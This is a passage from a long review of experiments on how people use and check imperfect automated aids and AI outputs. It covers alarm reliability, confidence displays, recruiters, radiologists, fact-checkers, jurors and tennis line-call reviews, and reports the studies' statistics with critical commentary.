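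Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents when the errors had been on easy diagrams and 25 when they had been on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Errors on easy diagrams did significantly reduce people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, so perhaps projection affects opinions more than bids. Its effects on bids may also cancel out in the average, because someone who saw failures on easy diagrams could bid less for easy ones and more for hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors when it is easy to notice.

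The bids also give a rough measure of how strongly people respond to an error rate. A bidder who cares only about average earnings should offer 50 cents times the chance of success, so a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance, even though the tool had succeeded 90% of the time in the demonstration. Participants had to write their own requests and may have doubted their skill at it. But if that doubt had reduced every estimate in the same proportion, the bid after five errors would have been 15 cents, and it was 21. Ten diagrams are a small sample, which justifies some of this reluctance to lower the bid further.

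### Confidence shown with each output

If each output comes with an informative score, and people take it in, they don't have to infer from an overall accuracy rate how reliable a single output is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues describe two gaps between a language model's internal confidence and users' confidence in its answers. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely users' confidence does. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well users' confidence does. A model might internally assign 90% to one answer and 55% to another, but explain both so fluently that users are 85% confident in each.

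Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no better. Users' estimates became more accurate when the researchers rewrote the explanations to express the model's internal confidence.

People can use numbers too. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people switched to an AI's prediction more often when its confidence score was high. The experiment compared choices made by the same person, which Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment could not do.

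Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with explanations in two further experiments on students. In the first, 100 students solved ten difficult visual puzzles, alone or with an AI that was right on six. Some of those with the AI saw only its answer. Others also saw its probability for every option, a written explanation from a language model, or a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the answer. In the second, 80 students answered ten questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT), again with an AI that was right on six. *Error recovery* is the share of the AI's wrong answers for which the student gave the correct answer.

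| What students saw with the AI's answer | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: error recovery | LSAT: accuracy | LSAT: error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Language model's explanation | 57.0% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Seeing the AI's answer in any form more than doubled accuracy on the puzzles from 24.6%. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the forms of help. The difference in error recovery looks large but fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), with only 20 students in each group. The probabilities came from a different model than the explanations, so students in the two groups were not judging the same system. Students rated the probabilities as clearer, and that difference was significant.

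Students answered the law-school questions significantly more accurately when they saw the language model's explanations than when they saw probabilities, expert-written explanations (55.5%) or only the AI's answer (48.5%). The model's explanations were the only kind of help that brought students above the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Two thirds of the 24-point gain over the answer alone came from students accepting more of the AI's right answers, and one third from correcting more of its wrong ones. The paper also reports a significant difference in error recovery, but the test statistic is identical to the one for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

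The probabilities may have failed to help on these questions because they contained little information. The model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, while the other model, used for the puzzles, spread its probabilities more widely. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule on the puzzle data, which accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the second and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have got 69.5% right, compared with the 60.5% that students got when they saw the same probabilities. Its score was calculated afterwards from the same students' answers, and nobody has tested it on a new group.

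## Experiments with alarms and monitoring tasks

In psychology experiments on alarms, participants typically run a simulated plant or aircraft while doing other tasks. When an alarm goes off, they can act on it or ignore it, and often they can first check the *raw data*, such as the gauge reading that triggered it. Participants in the speed-dating and loan experiments couldn't check whether an output was right before deciding.

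### Responding without checking

In the simplest alarm experiments, participants see the alarms without the raw data behind them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave people alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to all or none of the alarms.

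Matching leads to more mistakes than responding to every alarm when most alarms are valid. Suppose 70% of alarms are valid, people can't tell which ones, and both kinds of error are equally serious. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 70% of them is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The difference in accuracy is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when 75% of alarms are valid.

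If missing an emergency is worse than responding to a false alarm, people should be more willing to respond, but the best policy is still to respond to every alarm or to none. For example, when 25% of alarms are valid, responding to all of them is best if a miss is more than three times as bad as responding to a false alarm.

*Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, by Ellerby and Tunney, describes research suggesting that people match probabilities instinctively but can overrule the instinct. Someone who matched a stated accuracy of 90% would reject one output in ten, more or less at random, and be right 82% of the time.

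### What people do when they can check

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by solving subtraction problems while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light signalled a faulty container and a green light a good one. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. They gained two points for a correct decision, lost two for a wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each correct order.

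Manzey and colleagues used an alarm system that caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones in every condition. They changed only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of alarms were valid. The system's overall accuracy rose only from 61% to 76% across these conditions.

Participants practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the system was right and wrong. The experiments therefore test how people use a rate they already know, but can't show whether people would find it out for themselves.

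In the first experiment, 56 participants had no raw data to check. When half or fewer of the alarms were valid, the average response rates looked like almost perfect probability matching, but individuals responded very differently. Of the 35 people in these conditions, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to every one. When 70% or 90% of the alarms were valid, 16 of 21 people responded to nearly all of them.

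In the other three experiments, participants could check the raw data, which always gave the right answer. The table shows the most common response to an alarm.

| Share of alarms that were valid | No raw data | Check takes 8 seconds | Check takes 14 seconds | Check takes 8 seconds, with an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
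| 50% | Evenly split | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Follow | Check | Check | Follow |
| 90% | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow |

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often when half of the alarms were valid, because uncertainty is greatest there, and least often when 10% or 90% were valid. But in the second experiment, people checked most of the alarms even when only 10% were valid. They made the right decision on 98% of those alarms, compared with 82% when 70% of alarms were valid.

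Some of this checking was probably wasteful. When 10% of alarms were valid, a block of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, and ignoring them all would have been right 90% of the time. Raising that to 98% was worth about 13 points. But in the three conditions with the lowest share of valid alarms, participants with raw data sent an average of 14 fewer orders than those without it, which lost them 21 points. When half of the alarms were valid, checking all of them could have earned about 100 points more than guessing. These estimates are rough because they compare different groups of people, but checking seems to gain far more points than it loses when 50% of alarms are valid, and slightly fewer than it loses when 10% are.

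People were less careful to avoid reworking a good container than to avoid missing a faulty one, although both errors cost two points. They mostly accepted a one in ten risk of needless rework when 90% of alarms were valid, but refused the same risk of a miss when 10% were valid. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story made misses seem worse, or that people find it more forgivable to err by following an alarm than by ignoring it.

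### Workload

Increasing the time each check took from 8 to 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a task in which participants opened and closed valves to replace coolant changed their behavior much more. With this extra task, they ignored most alarms when 10% were valid and followed most when 70% were valid.

The extra task also affected how people treated green lights. When 2% of green lights were wrong, people almost never checked them. When 7% were wrong, people checked about 40% of green lights when they had two tasks and about 9% when they had three.

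This is roughly what rational inattention predicts, because fewer outputs are worth checking when attention is scarcer. But with equal penalties, the theory also predicts that people will check as often at 30% validity as at 70%. People checked more at 30%, so they must have had another reason to avoid misses.

The experiments probably overstate how readily people follow alarms, because responding took only a few clicks. In a real plant, shutting down a section takes far more work, and the raw data don't always show whether an alarm is correct.

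Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that ignoring alarms harms safety, while checking all of them harms productivity. They tested *likelihood alarms*, which might reduce both problems by using more than two levels to indicate how probable a fault is. According to Manzey and colleagues, such alarms significantly improve decisions when people have no other information.

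### False alarms and misses

Eye tracking records checking more directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for ground targets and watch gauges for system failures. Some had no automatic alerts, some had perfect ones, and others had alerts with 60% *reliability*, the usual term in alarm research for a system's overall accuracy. The unreliable alerts produced mainly false alarms for one group and mainly misses for another. Pilots in these two groups knew which kind of error to expect but not the 60% figure.

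| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 60% reliable, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, high workload | 19 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay is measured from the alert, or from the failure itself for pilots without alerts. Alerts were 60% reliable whether pilots expected misses or false alarms, but the two groups checked differently. Pilots who expected misses watched the gauges more than pilots without alerts did, and looked immediately when an alert sounded. Pilots who expected false alarms were slow to look and then spent several more seconds confirming that the failure was real.

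Every group detected all the failures when the workload was low, but when it was high, both groups with unreliable alerts detected far fewer than the pilots without alerts. Each group had only about ten pilots, with ten failures per pilot, so the exact detection rates are uncertain.

### The reliability below which an aid does harm

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with an automated aid than without one when the aid is less than about 70% reliable. Other researchers still use this estimate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, puts the threshold at 70 to 75%.

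An aid can't harm someone who knows when to ignore it, so any reliability threshold below which aids do harm partly reflects how people use bad aids. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon suggested that people do this to save effort for their other tasks. If so, people could do worse on the automated task but better on the others.

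In a later experiment, people monitored a process with alarms that sometimes missed a problem. Even those whose alarms were 69% reliable did better at monitoring than people without alarms, but they needed more effort and did worse on a second task. A reliability of 69% is too close to 70% to refute the estimate, but the experiment does show that whether researchers judge an aid helpful can depend on which task they consider.

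A single threshold also can't apply to every task, because an aid's value depends on how well people do without it. The game-show adviser with 60% accuracy still helped people because they were not very good at spotting the right contestant themselves. The 70% estimate is best read as an average over the mostly easy monitoring tasks in the older studies.

Above the threshold, people's usual mistake is to use the aid too little. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend on aids more as reliability rises, but by less than the improvement justifies. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if both kinds of case were equally common and it favored neither answer. The aid also estimated its certainty each time. People who used it still did little better than the least efficient ways of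 combining two opinions would predict, and they combined its judgments with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

### Telling people the reliability

Manzey and colleagues told all their participants the true rates, so their experiments can't show what difference the information made. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested its effect with a simulated device that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. The device sends a laser signal, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

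The researchers judged reliance by comparing each person's readiness to shoot with the best level given the device's reliability. Suppose 80% of targets that don't reply are hostile and both kinds of error count equally. A soldier should then shoot unless what they see is more than four times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. If 60% are hostile, that threshold drops to 1.5 times.

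Bryant (2009) reports in *Combat Identification (15au)* that participants had difficulty estimating the identification device's reliability from experience. They trusted and relied on the device more appropriately when they were told the true figure. In a later experiment from the same project, people distinguished friends from enemies better when the display included a symbol that faded as reliability fell.

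A false accuracy figure may affect people's expectations of a system more than their use of it. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told people that a 75% reliable system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. Those told 90% had a roughly accurate view of the system after the first day, but those told 60% still underrated it at the end of both experiments, which lasted two and four days. Even so, the groups used the system in much the same way.

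The low figure had a lasting effect, as in the second speed-dating experiment, where a low stated accuracy also seemed harder to correct than a high one. The small effect on use is harder to reconcile with the combat study. Perhaps a stated figure affects what people do mainly when they can't easily judge the system from experience, as was the case for Wang and colleagues' participants.

Correcting people's trust may not be enough to change how well they use a system. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to match people's trust to an aid's capabilities, but it did not make their use of the advice more accurate. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people got immediate feedback on their answers while the reliability of their aid varied. Their performance changed with the aid's reliability, but their stated trust did not.

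### How much people look at before accepting a diagnosis

An alarm needs only one check, but a diagnosis may rest on several readings, and people can look at some and skip the rest. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers measured complacency by comparing the readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis with the readings needed to verify it.

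Participants checked less than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who had checked least. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more than the others, though still not always enough. Because the checking itself was recorded, these results are better evidence of incomplete checking than a count of errors would be. They don't show whether a full check would have been worth the effort.

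When an automated aid fails in one way, people may learn to guard only against that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some participants with an aid that failed to report faults and only warned the others that failures might occur. The first group watched more closely for unreported faults and missed fewer of them, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the second group and followed wrong ones just as often.

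Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that the system's failures affected people's later behavior more than its correct recommendations did. Some participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the check. Others had looked at the readings that contradicted it but discounted them or did not take them in, so more checking would not have helped them.

In several earlier experiments, people accepted more of the wrong advice from a more reliable aid, as would be expected if a good record makes people complacent. But in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants rejected wrong advice equally often from the more and less reliable aids, and accepted more of the correct advice from the more reliable one.

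### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who do check may still overlook errors, especially when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It arises partly because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

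Some of these misses may happen because people accidentally give the wrong response. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct an answer they had just given, the effect almost disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections in a harder search that resembled baggage screening, people still missed many rare targets. The effect therefore seems real for difficult searches, which probably include checking a long document or a scan for a subtle mistake.

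If people miss errors in a system's outputs at the same rates as they missed tools in these images, they would miss a larger share of the errors when the system is more accurate. Among 10,000 outputs, a 90% accurate system makes 1,000 errors, and a person who checks every output would miss 160 of them. A 99% accurate system makes 100 errors, and the same person would miss 30. A tenfold drop in errors would therefore reduce the number missed only about fivefold.

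Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses. Yin, Su and Li proposed planting errors as a way to pay people for checking. Planted errors might also reduce misses, because they make errors less rare.

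## Experiments with working professionals

Most participants so far were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Recruiters and radiologists have years of practice and often have information about a case that the system lacks. This could help them catch the system's errors, or just make them more inclined to overrule it.

### Recruiters with better and worse systems

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, hired at their usual hourly rates. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on the applicants' likely mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for each one. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

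Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to one of three recommendation systems or to none. The instructions gave the system's past accuracy as about 75%, about 85% or more than 99%. The first two systems were real algorithms with roughly those accuracy rates, and the third simply gave the right answers. The instructions also described the company as "very pleased" with the candidates from the 85% system but only "pleased" with those from the 75% system.

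Recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their system, and were told after each decision whether it was right. They got no feedback on the remaining 32. The table covers those 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figures are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| | No system | 75% system | 85% system | Perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
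| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score out of 10, including confidence | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the 75% accurate system than with the 85% accurate one because the more accurate system led them to "fall asleep at the wheel". The evidence for this is mixed. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer, but still of borderline significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06), on the ten-point score, which also rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes confidence in wrong ones.

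The difference in time is much clearer. The 75% system made recruiters spend 50% longer on each application than recruiters with no system, while those with the 85% system spent about as long as those with none. Recruiters with the 75% system did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have thought longer about the same information.

Following the system too often also can't explain the 85% group's results. If these recruiters had followed every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. Like the participants in the loan experiment, they lost accuracy by overruling correct recommendations. Even people who had read that their system was right more than 99% of the time overruled it on 15% of applications, and they were wrong every time.

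Dell'Acqua supports the opposite view with a statistical analysis in which accuracy falls when people follow the better system more often. But the analysis assumes that the systems affect accuracy only through how often people follow them, even though the better system also gives better recommendations.

The 53% rate at which recruiters followed the weaker system is also puzzling. A recruiter who ignored the system would still agree with it about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If 53% were the rate of agreement, the accuracy results would imply that recruiters rejected about 95% of the system's wrong recommendations. That is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone were wrong about 28% of applicants. Perhaps Dell'Acqua's measure of following the system required more than agreeing with it.

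Experienced recruiters, who made up 72% of the sample, gained 3.1 percentage points from the 75%-accurate system, while the others gained 0.4. With the perfect system, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the others gained 16.8. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced people think more independently, which helps when the system is weak and hurts when it is excellent. The idea is plausible, but the groups are small and both differences could be due to chance.

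### How a more precise system could lower accuracy

Dell'Acqua's experiment tests a simple model. An applicant is good with probability *p*, and the system gives a signal *s* between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good applicants and low for bad ones. A parameter *a* measures the system's precision. At *a* = 1 the signal is useless, and as *a* grows it approaches certainty. After seeing the signal, the recruiter's probability that the applicant is good (the *posterior*) is

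$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{s^{a-1}\,p}{s^{a-1}\,p + (1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

A correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter can accept the system's answer or study the application and find out the truth, which reduces the payoff by *C*, where *C* is less than one half. Studying guarantees a payoff of 1 − *C*, so it is worthwhile only if the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the recruiter accepts the system's answer without studying the application, much as in the rational inattention model.

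As the system improves, the decisions of a recruiter with no strong prior opinion first become less accurate and then more accurate. If the system is useless, the recruiter studies every application and always decides correctly. If the system is perfect, the recruiter studies none and is still always right. In between, the recruiter accepts some of the system's wrong answers.

If half the applicants are good and effort costs 0.1, replacing a 75% accurate system with an 87.5% accurate one raises the share of applications that the recruiter doesn't study from 20% to 59%. The table shows the effect on accuracy. Its last column assumes that studying an application gives the right answer only 72% of the time, which was the accuracy of Dell'Acqua's recruiters without a system.

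| Accuracy of the system alone | Joint accuracy if effort is always right | Joint accuracy if effort is right 72% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 72% |
| 75% | 99.0% | 79% |
| 87.5% | 98.4% | 89% |
| 93.75% | 98.9% | 94% |

The better system lowers joint accuracy by 0.6 percentage points if effort always works, but raises it by about ten points if effort is as fallible as it was for these recruiters. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped rather than U-shaped, meaning that a perfect system would beat a useless one. Joint accuracy can still dip, but in this example it dips by only about one percentage point, and the dip disappears once the system alone is right about 64% of the time.

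Dell'Acqua's second result, that people who underrate a system make better decisions with it, also depends on the model's assumption that extra effort can only help. In practice, someone who underrates a good system may study the case and replace the system's right answer with a wrong one.

The model is therefore most relevant to tasks where a careful person almost always gets the right answer, such as comparing a figure with its source document. In those tasks, an employer would face the problem behind Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox, which is that a better system gives people less reason to check its work.

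### Radiologists who saw the system's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. For some patients, the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI's probabilities were based on the X-ray alone. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI. In one version of the experiment, these readings were at least two weeks apart.

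Before the experiment, the radiologists read how well the AI detected different conditions and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research. They also looked at fifty examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them significantly more accurate on average. It also made the radiologists about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history, however, improved their estimates by about 4%.

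The average effect was small because gains and losses roughly canceled. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

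$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{odds from own reading})$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds that the condition is present. The best-fitting model puts *b*, the weight radiologists gave this evidence, at 0.26 and *d*, the weight they gave their own reading, at 0.88. Both weights would be 1 if radiologists correctly combined two independent sources. For example, if a radiologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by nine, the right answer is 69%, but with these weights the radiologist would say 34%.

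Giving the AI too little weight reduces its benefit but can't explain why it made some estimates worse, because an estimate that moves too little in the right direction still improves. The second mistake in the model is treating the AI's reading as independent of one's own. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 40% chance. Taken alone, the AI's figure is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds by six. But the radiologist has looked at the same X-ray, and if one faint shadow explains both readings, the AI's figure adds very little. Radiologists who saw an AI probability between 20% and 60% raised their own estimates on average, when the researchers calculated that they should have lowered them.

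Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, it would be best to give them the AI's probabilities far more often.

An overall accuracy rate would not help radiologists correct the second mistake. They would need to know how often the AI is right on cases where they have already seen the same evidence it used, and they can't get that from any published figure.

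### Deciding what to automate and what to disclose

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Agarwal and colleagues, offers employers a way to divide work between people and an AI system without modelling each of these mistakes separately. It measures how often people are right at each level of AI confidence. If the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, *V*(*x*) is the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. This share already includes the effects of overconfidence, mistrust and reduced effort.

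The first use of *V* is to decide what to automate. If an AI with calibrated probabilities decides alone, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The employer should automate the decision wherever that probability is higher than *V*(*x*).

The second use is to decide what to tell people about the remaining cases. Suppose the AI gives half of them a probability of 40% and half 60%. The employer could show the exact figures or tell people that every case has a 50% chance. The exact figures are better if people's average accuracy at 40% and 60% is higher than their accuracy at 50%. If this holds for every such pair, *V* is *convex* and full disclosure is always best. *V* might not be convex if confident figures made people stop trying, as Dell'Acqua's theory suggests.

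In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 American adults, recruited online, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They knew that the AI's probabilities were calibrated.

| AI's probability that a statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the figure are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
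| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a statement a 33% to 69% probability of being true, and worse outside that range. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put that probability at 100% than when it put it at 50%. This drop in effort was too small to make disclosure harmful, and *V* was approximately convex.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried five policies based on these measurements.

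| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show people the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, give people no individual probabilities on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
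| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Showing people the AI's probabilities raised accuracy by 3.5 points when they had to decide every case, but by only 0.2 points when the AI had already handled the cases where its confidence was high. Showing confidence as one of three levels worked as well as showing exact figures, which suggests that people don't need much precision in a confidence score.

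The method's predictions were close, though it assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. It slightly underestimated how well people do without the AI, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate the effect of a better AI. GPT-4o, the AI in the experiment, was right on 73% of statements, while GPT-5.6 Sol with web access is right on 86.4%. With Sol, the best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but it would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities exactly as they did to GPT-4o's.

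### Professionals compared with online participants

The fact-checkers and the radiologists both responded too weakly to the AI, but apparently for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues fitted the same kind of weights to the fact-checkers and found a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on the fact-checkers' own information. Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their mistrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

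The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess, because it rests on only one group of each. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, so they kept getting evidence about the AI's quality. They were also judging obscure facts, and it may be harder for people to tell how much they know about those.

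Professional experience did not reliably help people use a system well. Among the radiologists, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI predicted who would benefit from it. Radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately benefited more, as in Caplin and colleagues' experiment with photographs.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a stated accuracy on professionals. Dell'Acqua changed the stated accuracy, the tone of the description and the system itself together. Recruiters probably learned little about the difference from the practice round, since over eight applications a 75% accurate system makes two mistakes on average and an 85% accurate system makes about one. The description may therefore have influenced them more than the practice did, but they could also have noticed later that the weaker system's recommendations made less sense. The radiologists all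 received the same information about the AI's performance, so that experiment shows only that they gave its readings too little weight despite having detailed information.

The radiologists were reading past cases, so they could not harm a patient. They were still about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. Payments for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of the AI.

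### Jurors who learn the error rates

A doctor who overrules an AI may later have to defend that decision in court. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's advice. If doctors expect this, they have a reason to follow an AI's advice regardless of how accurate they think it is.

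In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether error rates change jurors' views. They had 1,334 American adults read about a patient or family suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then say whether the radiologist had met the duty of care (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The table shows the share who said no.

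| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears have an abnormality | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A fifth group learned that the AI had found the abnormality and that half of its positive findings are false. They sided with the patient less often than people who did not learn this rate.

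These rates describe the kind of output the radiologist had, while an overall accuracy figure does not. If half of an AI's flags are false, a radiologist who sees nothing on the scan has a fair reason to reject a flag. The participants knew the flag had been right in this case, so the rate reminded them of what the radiologist could have known at the time.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathize more with radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% rate well, but fits the 1% rate less well because that rate makes the AI look very reliable. Participants told the 1% rate may have reasoned instead that if such a good system missed the bleed, a competent radiologist could have missed it too.

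The study changed only the information about error rates in the case, so that information must have caused the difference. But the study tested only one value of each rate, and participants might have reacted the same way to a false-alarm rate of 10% or 90%. If so, they were responding to the reminder that AI makes mistakes and paying little attention to the number. Real jurors would also hear far more evidence, and lawyers on both sides would argue about what the rates mean.

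## Behaviour recorded where systems are in use

Workplace records show what people do when errors matter more than they did in the experiments, but nobody has varied the stated accuracy in these settings while keeping everything else the same. A study of tennis umpires and another of child-welfare staff measured behaviour across thousands of decisions. Most of the evidence on military targeting and facial recognition is testimony and journalism.

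### Tennis umpires whose calls can be overturned

In 2006, professional tennis began using Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras that calculates where a ball landed, to review officials' calls. Officials call the ball "in" or "out" without seeing the calculation. If a player challenges the call, a stadium screen shows Hawk-Eye's result, which stands if the two differ.

Hawk-Eye's makers report an average error of 3.6 millimeters, but the men's tour treats every reading as correct. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) also assumed the readings were correct when they used them to grade officials in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*. That assumption is safe for most balls but less so for the closest ones. If readings are off by an average of 3.6 millimeters, measured across the line, and equally often in each direction, Hawk-Eye would put about 9% of the balls that land within 20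 millimeters of the line on the wrong side. Those errors would affect all the matches in the study, so they are unlikely to explain a change in officials' calls.

Hawk-Eye had recorded some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare 109 matches without review to 589 with it. Officials called close balls "in" more often when players could challenge. Without review, they wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line, and review raised this share by 8.6 percentage points. For balls that landed up to 20 millimeters inside the line, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

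The likely reason is that wrongly calling a ball out is more awkward to correct than wrongly calling it in. Reversing a wrong "in" call made during a rally settles who won the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision. After a public reversal during a match, officials also shifted later close calls away from the mistake they had just made, and the shift was larger if they had wrongly called a ball out.

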